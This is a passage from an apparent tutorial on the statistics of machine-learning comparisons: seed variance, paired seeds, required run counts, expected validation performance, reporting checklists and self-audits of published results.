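A year later, Reimers and Gurevych (2018) tested how often the usual comparison would show a difference between two identical methods. In *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, they trained 100,000 copies of one network on each of seven tasks, changing only the random seed. They split the copies into two groups, treated the groups as rival methods, and counted how often the groups differed significantly at the 5% level.

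| What they compared | How often the test found a "significant" difference |
|---|---|
| One run from each group | 11% to 34% |
| The best of 50 runs from each group, chosen on development data | 9% to 29% |
| 25 runs from each group | 5% |

The first two rows use a test that resamples the test examples. This can show that one trained model is better than another, but not what other seeds would have produced. The second row is more surprising because both methods had equal budgets and a separate test set, so neither score was inflated. But each score still came from a single model, and a high development score was a weak predictor of that model's performance on test data.

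For the last row, Reimers and Gurevych used two tests that treat each run as one observation. Welch's t-test compares the averages and assumes roughly normal scores, but the two methods can have different spreads. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares matched pairs and doesn't assume normality, but it needs at least six pairs to reach p < 0.05. For unmatched runs they suggest the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether a run of A tends to beat a run of B. With three runs per method, the two-sided p-value of the Mann-Whitney test can't fall below 0.1.

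Tests of averages and tests of ranks can favor different methods when some runs fail. In the earlier RTE example, 80% of runs average 70 and the rest score 53, for an average of 66.6. Suppose a second method never fails and averages 68 with the same 2.5-point spread. Its average is 1.4 points higher, but the unstable method scores higher in 57% of single-run comparisons. The average is the better guide for someone who will train once and needs to avoid a failed run.

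Later advice mostly extends these ideas to several tasks. Bouthillier and colleagues note that tests which treat each dataset as one observation have little power with three to five datasets, the usual number in machine-learning papers. They describe an alternative that accepts a method only if it performs better on every dataset, after correcting for the number of tests. They also advise highlighting every method within the margin of error of the best one.

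### When matching seeds helps

With matched seeds, the researcher trains both methods on seed 1, then both on seed 2, and so on, and analyses the difference within each pair. If s is the spread across seeds for each method and ρ is the correlation between their scores on the same seed, the average difference over k pairs has variance

Var = 2s²(1 − ρ) / k

If two methods are each run k times and their scores have the same variance s², the difference between their mean scores has variance 2s²/k when the runs are unmatched. Matching the runs multiplies this variance by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between matched scores. At ρ = 0.9, matching reduces the variance as much as running each method ten times as often. At ρ = 0 it makes no difference, and when ρ is negative it increases the variance.

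Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found a case where pairing helps substantially. The experiment trained a government's tax policy in a simulated economy, with and without a universal basic income, on 22 shared seeds. Results from matched runs had correlations of 0.68 to 0.99, and for one training objective, matching seeds made the interval for the effect on income per head about ten times narrower. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determines which of a few tax regimes the learning settles into, and that adding a basic income doesn't change the regime.

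There is less reason to expect such correlations in fine-tuning, since fixing one of the two seeds barely reduced the spread on RTE in the experiment by Dodge and colleagues. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) reports a small check on image models, with only four runs, in which sharing a seed made no noticeable difference. Two training methods' scores for individual images correlated at 0.878 when the runs shared a seed and at 0.876 when they didn't.

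Using the same seed does even less to match models with different architectures. Networks with different layers draw different quantities of random numbers, so seed 7 doesn't give them related starting weights. Bouthillier and colleagues say that pairing initial weights here won't help much but won't hurt, and advise pairing when in doubt. Training and testing both methods on the same random data split is still possible and usually more valuable, because the split's difficulty cancels out of the difference between their scores.

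Bouthillier and colleagues overstate the gain from pairing in one place, where they add the two methods' standard deviations to get the standard deviation of an unpaired difference. For independent results, the variances add, so if each method has a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, not 4.

Their advice that pairing can't hurt also needs qualifying when there are few seeds. A paired analysis estimates the noise from k differences instead of 2k scores, so its interval needs a larger multiplier. The table gives the approximate correlation at which the smaller variance from pairing offsets the larger multiplier.

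| Seeds per method | Multiplier, unpaired | Multiplier, paired | Correlation needed for a narrower interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.78 | 4.30 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 2.78 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 2.10 | 2.26 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 0.06 |

*Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) uses a properly matched design. Its code sets the seed before creating the model and loading the data, so all four methods start from the same weights and get the examples in the same order. But most of its comparisons use three seeds, and with three seeds a sign test (which only counts how many pairs each method wins) can't give a p-value below 0.25. Matching is worth doing because it takes no extra compute, but it can't make up for having so few runs. Researchers should also choose between a paired and an unpaired analysis beforehand, since picking the one with the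 narrower interval afterwards is another form of selection.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

When two methods each have a spread of s over k seeds, the difference between their averages has a standard error of s√(2/k). With a 2-point spread, the 95% margin is 1.96 × 2 × √(2/k), which falls to 1 point at about 31 seeds per method. Even then, a method that is truly 1 point better would pass the test only half the time, because its measured lead would fall below 1 point as often as above it. To detect a true difference d with 80% probability, the researcher needs

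k = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² s² / d²

seeds per method, which is 63 for d = 1 and s = 2. The table gives the number for other cases. A t-test needs one or two more when the number is small.

| Spread between seeds | To detect 0.5 points | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 63 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 points | 252 | 63 | 16 |
| 2.5 points (BERT on RTE with the corrected optimiser) | 393 | 99 | 25 |

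Most papers use far fewer seeds. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, the observed difference between two methods must exceed about 4.5 points to be significant at the 5% level with three seeds per method, and 2.9 points with five. With five seeds per method, a true 1-point improvement would be detected about one time in nine.

*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) found no significant difference between methods in one noisy test environment when it compared them on five seeds. The researchers then simulated the test, assuming that the baselines' worst-case results were really 1.5 times those of their own method. Five seeds would have detected that difference 33% of the time, ten seeds 69%, and fifteen seeds 84%. When they ran fifteen seeds, the difference from every baseline was significant. The percentages are rough because the simulation reused the noise from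 the original five runs, but they show that the five-seed result was weak evidence that the methods performed equally.

Researchers often report a non-significant difference as evidence that two methods perform equally well. Knopov and Shvai show that supporting this claim requires fixing a margin before the experiment and finding that the whole 90% interval for the difference lies inside it. In the running example, this takes about 69 seeds per method for a 1-point margin, even if the methods are identical. Knopov and Shvai also analysed 25 BERT models that had been pretrained separately and then fine-tuned. For a 1-point margin, five runs per method would be enough on SST, where the scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, but RTE, where the standard deviation was 6.1 points, would need 636.

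The right number of seeds depends on the spread of the paired differences, which nobody knows beforehand. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends estimating the spread with a pilot of about ten seeds, then calculating how many seeds are needed to detect the smallest improvement worth caring about. A small pilot often gives too low a number. Knopov and Shvai simulated five-run pilots using 1,000 trained copies of an image classifier and used them to plan experiments that should confirm equivalence 80% of the time. Those experiments succeeded only 60% to 66% of the time. Planning with the upper end of an 80% confidence bound on the variance raised success to 78% to 80% but required more runs.

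### The probability of outperforming

With enough runs, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore propose asking how often A would beat B if each were trained once. They estimate this from k pairs of runs:

P(A > B) = (number of pairs in which A scores higher) / k

The procedure works like this:

1. Train each method k times, changing as many sources of randomness as possible, and match the seeds and data splits where that makes sense. If the runs aren't matched, pair them at random.
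2. Calculate the share of pairs that A wins.
3. Draw k pairs from the results at random, with repeats allowed, and calculate the share again. Do this many times and take the middle 95% of the shares as a confidence interval.
4. Conclude that A is better only if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75.

The lower end of the interval guards against noise, and the threshold of 0.75 is meant to exclude differences too small to matter. That value was chosen because it separated noise from typical published improvements on the five problems studied. For normally distributed scores, it corresponds to a lead of about 0.95 standard deviations, or 1.9 points in the running example. In that example, a method that is truly 1 point better would win only 64% of pairs. Of the two name-finding systems that Reimers and Gurevych reran, the better one would win roughly 72%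 of pairs, judging by their medians and spreads.

Bouthillier and colleagues compared this rule with common practice by simulating scores with the variances they had measured. A false positive means declaring a winner when the methods are equal, and a false negative means missing a method that truly wins at least 75% of pairs.

| Rule | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| One run each | About 10% | About 75% |
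| Average of 50 runs, with a fixed margin | Under 5% | About 90% |
| Probability of outperforming, 50 runs | About 5% | About 30% |

Averaging 50 runs misses more real improvements than a single run does because of the margin, which they set at about two standard deviations to match the average published improvement. A method that is 0.95 standard deviations better can clear that margin by luck in a single run, but an average of 50 runs almost never will. The 90% miss rate therefore comes from the fixed margin and is not a reason to avoid averaging. A t-test, whose margin shrinks as runs are added, would do much better, as they acknowledge.

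"Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks" recommends at least 29 runs per method, based on a formula meant to keep the false positive and false negative rates at 5% each. That formula assumes a test that compares every run of A with every run of B. The procedure above uses the data less efficiently because it compares each run with only one partner. With 29 pairs, A has to win at least 20, which happens about 83% of the time if its true probability of winning a pair is 0.75. At this sample size, the upper end of the interval is above 0.75 whenever the lower end is above 0.5, so the check for meaningful differences rules out additional results only with many more runs.

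### Are seeds enough?

Bethard agrees that researchers should compare distributions but objects to producing them by changing only the seed. To compare the best model each architecture can produce, Bethard would tune everything, including the seed, and then resample the test examples to see how much each best model's score might vary. To compare the full range of models the two architectures can produce, Bethard would vary all the hyperparameters, because changing only the seed gives a "small biased slice" of the possible models.

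If two identical methods each go through their own search, noise leads the searches to configurations of different quality, and a seed-only comparison treats that difference as a difference between the methods. In the running example, a t-test at the 5% level would declare a winner about 15% of the time with five reruns per method, 38% with 20, and about two thirds with 100, because more seeds give a more precise estimate of the accidental difference. This is consistent with the 5% that Reimers and Gurevych found for 25 runs, since both of their groups used the same configuration.

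Bethard cites Reimers and Gurevych's 2017 rerun of the two name-finding systems as an example of the risky practice, but the same paper contains the kind of comparison that Bethard recommends. To compare two types of output layer, Reimers and Gurevych drew hundreds of random configurations and trained each one with both types. On the name-finding task, one type scored higher in 210 of 232 configurations, with a median lead of 0.66 points. On event detection, the same type scored higher in only 38% of configurations.

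This design's weakness is that it compares typical configurations, while people normally use tuned ones. A method that tolerates poor settings can beat a rival in most random configurations and still lose to it after both are tuned. Comparing tuned methods requires repeating the whole search several times for each one, which often takes too much compute. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore recommend a compromise, a single search followed by fully randomised reruns.

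There are also designs in between. In the running example, one search with 20 reruns of the winner estimates a method's tuned average with a standard error of about 1.0 points. Five independent searches with four reruns of each winner reduce the standard error to 0.6 but require 170 training runs per method instead of 50.

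## What a report should state and how a reader can check it

A fair comparison needs two scores from the same procedure. But an accuracy of 77.5% on RTE could be the highest score from 30 trials or the average of ten reruns on new examples. Readers can tell which only if the report describes the search, the reruns, and the examples and seeds used for each.

| Item | What to write down | Why a reader needs it |
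|---|---|---|
| Search space | The range of every hyperparameter and how the values were drawn | A range centred on one method's best values favours that method |
| Number of trials | Every run that influenced the choice, including pilot runs, and the number of checkpoints per run | More chances mean more selection inflation |
| Seed design | A new seed for each trial, one seed for all, or several per configuration | It determines how much of the winner's lead is luck |
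| Search seeds | The list | Readers can check that none of them returns in the final runs |
| Selection set | Which examples, how many, and whether they also set the stopping point | A small set adds luck with the examples |
| Reporting set | Which examples, how many, and a statement that they played no part in any choice | New seeds don't remove luck with examples that helped to pick the winner |
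| Reporting seeds | The list, when the researchers fixed it, and what each seed controls | A spread that covers only the starting weights is too small |
| All rerun scores | Every score as well as the mean | Readers can see outliers and run their own tests |
| Failed runs | How many, what counted as a failure, and whether the mean includes them | Dropping failures raises the mean and shrinks the spread |
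| Gap between search score and rerun mean | Both numbers, on the same examples if possible | It measures the inflation directly |

To measure the gap properly, researchers need to score the reruns on both the selection set and the reporting set. If the search score comes from the selection set and the rerun scores come only from the reporting set, the gap also includes any difference in difficulty between the two sets. That difference can be large, as in Liu and Wang's scores for ELECTRA on RTE. Scoring the reruns on both sets separates difficulty from inflation. It takes no extra training and can't bias the result, because the configuration is already frozen.

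Most papers used to leave out the details readers need to judge selection inflation. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) checked 50 random papers from EMNLP 2018, a leading language-processing conference. They found that 92% described their data splits and 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameter values, but only 10% gave the number of trials, 10% gave any distribution of scores, and 8% gave the search ranges. Conferences have since introduced checklists, but Bethard's survey of 85 papers found no improvement in the use of seeds up to 2021.

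### The expected best of n trials

Dodge and colleagues also propose reporting the size of a search together with its results. Their measure, expected validation performance, is the best validation score a researcher would get, on average, from a random search of n trials. Researchers can estimate it from scores they already have, for every n up to the number of trials they ran.

The best of n independent trials scores at most v only when all n trials do. If a single trial has a chance P(V ≤ v) of scoring at most v, the best of n has a chance of P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. Nobody knows this probability exactly, so Dodge and colleagues replace it with the share of finished trials that scored at most v. Sort the scores of B finished trials from the lowest, v₁, to the highest, v_B. The share at or below the j-th score is j/B, and the estimate is

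Eₙ = Σⱼ vⱼ · [ (j/B)ⁿ − ((j − 1)/B)ⁿ ]

The term in brackets is the probability that the best of n draws is the j-th score. The original formula is easy to misapply because it uses the letter n for both B and n. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) restates the derivation because the original contains inaccuracies.

Suppose five trials on RTE scored 62, 66, 68, 70 and 74. For n = 2, the bracketed terms are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, and the estimate is 70.2. For n = 1, the estimate is the plain average, 68.

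Plotting Eₙ against n shows how much tuning a method needs. Dodge and colleagues trained a simple logistic regression classifier and a small neural network to sort film-review sentences into five classes, running 50 random trials of each. Logistic regression had the higher expected score in searches of fewer than ten trials, and the network did in longer searches. Reporting only each model's best score would have hidden this.

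The curve also gives a rough idea of how much tuning went into a published score. For BiDAF, a model that answers questions about a passage, the expected best score reached the published one only after 55 trials, or about 18 days of GPU time. The original paper didn't describe its tuning. On a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, a word-overlap baseline needed two trials to match its published score, and the newly proposed model needed 20. That suggests the baseline got much less tuning, although the counts depend on search ranges that Dodge and colleagues had to choose themselves.

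The formula assumes independent trials, so it suits random search but not Bayesian or manual search. It also can't predict results beyond B trials.

Expected validation performance shows how the best search score depends on the budget. Its main limitation is that search scores include luck, so it can't replace rerun scores. If 30 configurations are equally good and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the curve still rises by about 4 points between one trial and 30. If two methods are equally good, the noisier one will have the higher curve.

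Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimate is too low on average whenever n is greater than 1 and the scores vary. The formula treats the n trials as draws with repeats allowed. In the example above, two draws from five trials pick the same trial one time in five, and then the "best of two" is really the best of one. Their alternative averages the maximum over every set of n different trials, which gives the j-th score a weight of

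C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(B, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The table applies both estimates to the five scores.

| n | Repeats allowed | No repeats (unbiased) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| 2 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
| 3 | 71.4 | 72.2 |
| 4 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| 5 | 72.5 | 74.0 |

Tang and colleagues tested whether the bias matters in practice by fitting smooth distributions to real search results and simulating thousands of searches from them, so they knew the true expected best score. In one case with 25 trials per model, the average estimate ranked a simple network above an LSTM, an older type of language network, for n from 20 to 25, although the LSTM was actually better. They also tested the usual 95% interval for the estimate, which comes from resampling the finished trials many times. With 50 trials, these intervals contained the true value only about 70% of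 the time by n = 20. A resample can't contain a score above the best one already found, whereas a new search might.

At n = B, the unbiased estimate is the best score observed, so it varies from search to search as much as that score does. Researchers can reduce the bias of the original estimate by running many more trials than the largest n they plot.

### What the conference checklists ask

ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the main computational linguistics conferences, requires authors to fill in a checklist that draws partly on *Show Your Work*. Four of its questions cover much of the table above:

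- The number of examples in each data split, even for well-known benchmarks, because a small difference in accuracy may be significant on a large test set and meaningless on a small one.
- The total computing budget for all experiments, including those that didn't lead to the final results.
- How the authors searched for hyperparameters, the best values they found, and which dataset they tuned on. Authors should report the results of experiments that they stopped early or that didn't win, and they shouldn't tune on the evaluation data except in special circumstances.
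- Error bars or similar statistics, and whether each result is a single run, an average, or the maximum over several seeds. Each test score should come with the same model's validation score.

Authors may answer "no" to a checklist question if they give a reason, but the organisers can reject a paper without review if its authors systematically fail to point to the relevant sections or explain their answers. Readers can look up the answers too, because from EMNLP 2025 on, the conferences publish the completed checklist as an appendix to each accepted paper, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

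The current ACL questions don't directly cover the number of trials, the search ranges or the seeds. An author can answer the question about statistics honestly by labelling a score as the best of 20 seeds. NAACL was more specific in the *Reproducibility Checklist* for its 2021 conference, where it asked for the "exact number of training and evaluation runs" and the bounds for each hyperparameter.

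The NeurIPS conference asks authors to report the data splits, the hyperparameters and how they chose them. Its guidance on error bars is more detailed than ACL's. Authors should state which source of variation the bars cover (for example, initialisation or the data split), how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. NeurIPS also asks whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments, for example in preliminary or failed runs.

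NeurIPS advises authors to report a "2-sigma" error bar rather than claim a 96% confidence interval when they haven't checked that their errors are normal. But with three seeds, even if the scores are normal, an interval of two standard errors on either side of the mean contains the true average only about 82% of the time. NeurIPS doesn't ask for the number of seeds in its question on error bars, so authors should include it themselves.

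Authors can also answer "no" to the question about error bars, and the guidelines give needing too much computation as an example of a proper reason. NeurIPS (2022) used the same example four years earlier. The reason is fair for a model that takes a week to train, but ten more runs of a base-size model on RTE take an hour or less.

Neither conference asks whether the final runs used different seeds from the search, or how far the winning configuration's score fell on retraining. Authors can therefore complete either checklist truthfully and still report an inflated score.

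### One made-up experiment, reported twice

The following experiment and all its numbers are invented. A report that gives readers what they need might look like this:

> We fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on RTE. We held out 249 of the 2,490 training examples as a selection set and trained on the rest. After four pilot runs, we drew 30 random configurations (learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.00005 on a log scale, batch size 16 or 32, and 5 or 10 epochs) and trained each once, with seeds 1 to 30. Two trials ran out of memory, and we ranked them last. We scored every model only after its final epoch. The best trial scored 77.5% on the selection set, with a learning rate of 0.000031, a batch size of 16 and 10 epochs. We trained this configuration again, unchanged, with seeds 101 to 110, which we had listed before the search. Each seed set the starting weights, data order and dropout. On the official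 validation set of 277 examples, which we had not used before, the ten runs scored 74.0, 71.8, 73.3, 70.8, 75.1, 72.6, 71.5, 73.6, 52.7 and 72.9. The mean is 70.8%, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, and the median is 72.7%. The run at 52.7% predicted the same label for every example. We count it as a failure and include it in the mean. On the selection set, the same ten models average 71.9%, 5.6 points below the best trial's score in the search.

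The same researchers could have written this instead:

> We fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on RTE and tuned the hyperparameters with random search. We fixed the random seed for reproducibility. Our model reaches a validation accuracy of 77.5%.

Nothing in the short version is false, but its score is 6.7 points higher than the average of the reruns. Two of those points come from the failed run. The search tried the winning configuration only once, so it didn't reveal that the configuration sometimes fails. Most readers would also assume that "validation accuracy" refers to the official validation set, but the researchers used their own selection set. The score wouldn't look suspicious either, because Liu and Wang, Chen and colleagues, and Fregonara and colleagues have published results for RoBERTa-base on RTE ranging from 73.6% to 79.8%.

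### Checking a published score

A reader can work through these steps in order and stop as soon as the answer is clear:

1. Find out what the headline number is: a single run, the best of several, or an average. For ACL conferences since EMNLP 2025, the published checklist should point to the answer.
2. Find out which examples the researchers used to pick the configuration and the checkpoint, and which they used for the score. If they used the same examples for both, the score is probably inflated, whatever the seeds.
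3. Count the chances the winner had. Include pilot runs, and multiply the trials by the number of checkpoints if the researchers kept the best one. If a paper gives only its total computing time, divide that by the length of one run. A project that used 60 GPU-hours on half-hour runs trained about 120 models, even if its authors mention only a grid of 12.
4. Compare the search seeds with the reporting seeds. If 42 is the only seed in the paper or its code, the final run may simply repeat the winning trial.
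5. Look for missing failures. Warning signs include an average over fewer runs than the text promises and a spread of exactly zero over several seeds.
6. Check that the baseline went through the same steps. If the two budgets differ, Dodge and colleagues offer a useful rule: a method that wins with the smaller budget would probably also win with more, but when the method with the larger budget wins, the budget may be the reason. One lucky run can break this rule, so it works best with rerun averages.
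7. If the headline number is a search score, estimate how much of it could be luck.

For the last step, the inflation formula's value is largest when all configurations are equally good. The formula then reduces to m × s, where m is the expected maximum for the number of trials and s is the spread between seeds. The table gives the result in points.

| Trials | s = 0.5 points | s = 1 point | s = 2.5 points |
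|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 30 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 8.1 |

If each search score is already an average over k seeds, the reader should divide the estimate by √k. An error in the number of trials matters much less than an error in the spread. Guessing 30 trials when there were 100 makes the estimate about a fifth too low, but using half the real spread halves it. A reader with little time should therefore look for a good measurement of the spread on the same task, with a similar model and training recipe.

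Suppose a paper claims a 1.5-point improvement, based on the best of 30 trials, on a task where scores have a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds. Picking the best trial would inflate the score by an estimated 2 points, so luck could account for the whole improvement. The method may still be better, but the paper hasn't shown it. If the baseline's score is also the best of 30 equally noisy trials, most of the inflation cancels out, and the reader should check whether the difference is larger than the noise.

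The estimate is an upper limit on the average inflation, so a single search can exceed it. It also leaves out failed runs and part of the luck with examples. In the invented experiment, the nine successful reruns have a spread of 1.3 points, which gives an estimate of 2.7 points, about half of the 5.6 the researchers measured. The short version doesn't give the spread, so a reader could instead use the 2.5 points that Zhang and colleagues measured for BERT on RTE, which gives an estimate of 5.1 points.

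### Researchers who audited their own results

Researchers can measure how much luck affected a result by rerunning their experiments, while readers can only estimate it. Several researchers reran theirs in 2026 and published what they found.

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, tested a way to process images with less computation in a model that answers questions about pictures. They trained their main configurations with three seeds and reported the spread. They disclosed in an appendix that each seed changed the starting weights and dropout but was not passed to the part of Hugging Face's Trainer that shuffles the data. Contrary to what a reader would assume, all three runs saw the 665,000 training examples in the same order.

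Liu and Wu call their spreads a lower bound on the full variation between seeds. This is true on average over all possible data orders, but three runs on one particular order can vary more than usual. They expect proper shuffling to widen the spreads only modestly. The BERT experiment gives some support for this, since fixing the data order removed only about 6% of the variance on RTE, but RTE is tiny next to their dataset, and nobody has tested the effect on their model. They propose resetting all the random number generators just before training, which takes one line of code. Printing the first few training examples under two different seeds is a good way to check that the order changes.

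In another case, the seed determined the control group. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) looks for the few attention heads (small parallel units in each layer of a language model) that perform a particular job. To test whether these are the right heads, Xu switches them off and checks whether the model fails at the job. As a control, Xu switches off the same number of heads in the same layers, chosen at random with a single seed, 123.

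In one test of Pythia 1B, this control unexpectedly raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05% when the random heads were switched off. Xu repeated the control with eight more seeds, which averaged 8.02% and reached at most 28.30%, so the original seed had given the highest result of the nine. Xu also ran three more experiments to look for a cause, found no consistent one, and concluded that the jump was mostly seed variation.

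Nothing suggests that anyone picked seed 123 for its result. Xu checked three models this way, and any given seed has about a 30% chance of ranking first out of nine on at least one of them. Seed 123 gave ordinary results on the other two models.

Xu recommends at least five seeds when a control shows a large or unexpected effect, and considers one seed adequate when the effect is small and in the expected direction. This rule is weak because researchers will repeat only the results that surprise them. If seed 123 had given a result near 4%, the control would have looked normal, and no one would have noticed the wide variation between seeds.

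In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much "improvement" an evaluation can produce when the model hasn't changed. They studied self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers, using LoRA on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. They also ran the same evaluation on a frozen copy of the model, which received no training.

With one answer per problem, the frozen copy seemed to learn six of 200 mathematics problems and forget nine between two evaluations. Most of this came from how the server batched requests. When the researchers sent requests one at a time, changed verdicts fell from 16 to 4. When they took 128 answers per problem and compared the shares that were correct, the frozen copy seemed to learn no problems and forget one.

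They also tested a published measure of new ability, which counts problems that the original model never solved in 128 attempts and the trained model solved at least once. By this measure, the frozen copy gained 7 of 25 problems. It solved each of the seven only once, by luck, so requiring two correct answers reduced its gain to zero and seemed to fix the measure.

That zero was due to luck. Xu and colleagues had evaluated the untrained model at the start of every experiment, so they already had 11 evaluations, which make 110 before-and-after pairs. Across these pairs, the corrected measure averaged 5.8%, higher than the 4.8% it gave for one run of self-training. With only four evaluations, the average could range from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four they used. They needed nine to stay within two percentage points of the average from all 11.

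Testing a frozen model reveals only the noise in the evaluation. Training adds more noise, which Xu and colleagues measured by running each method with three seeds. On 60 competition problems, self-training by majority vote changed accuracy by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points, so a researcher who ran only one seed could have reported either a gain or a loss. Learning from a stronger model's answers raised accuracy by 13.0, 14.7 and 15.8 points, far above that range.

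Someone tuning on RTE can build a similar no-change baseline by training the default configuration 30 times with different seeds and subtracting the average score from the best one. The difference is the inflation, including the effect of failed runs, for a search in which every configuration is equally good. The 30 runs take one to three hours on a single GPU for a base-size model.
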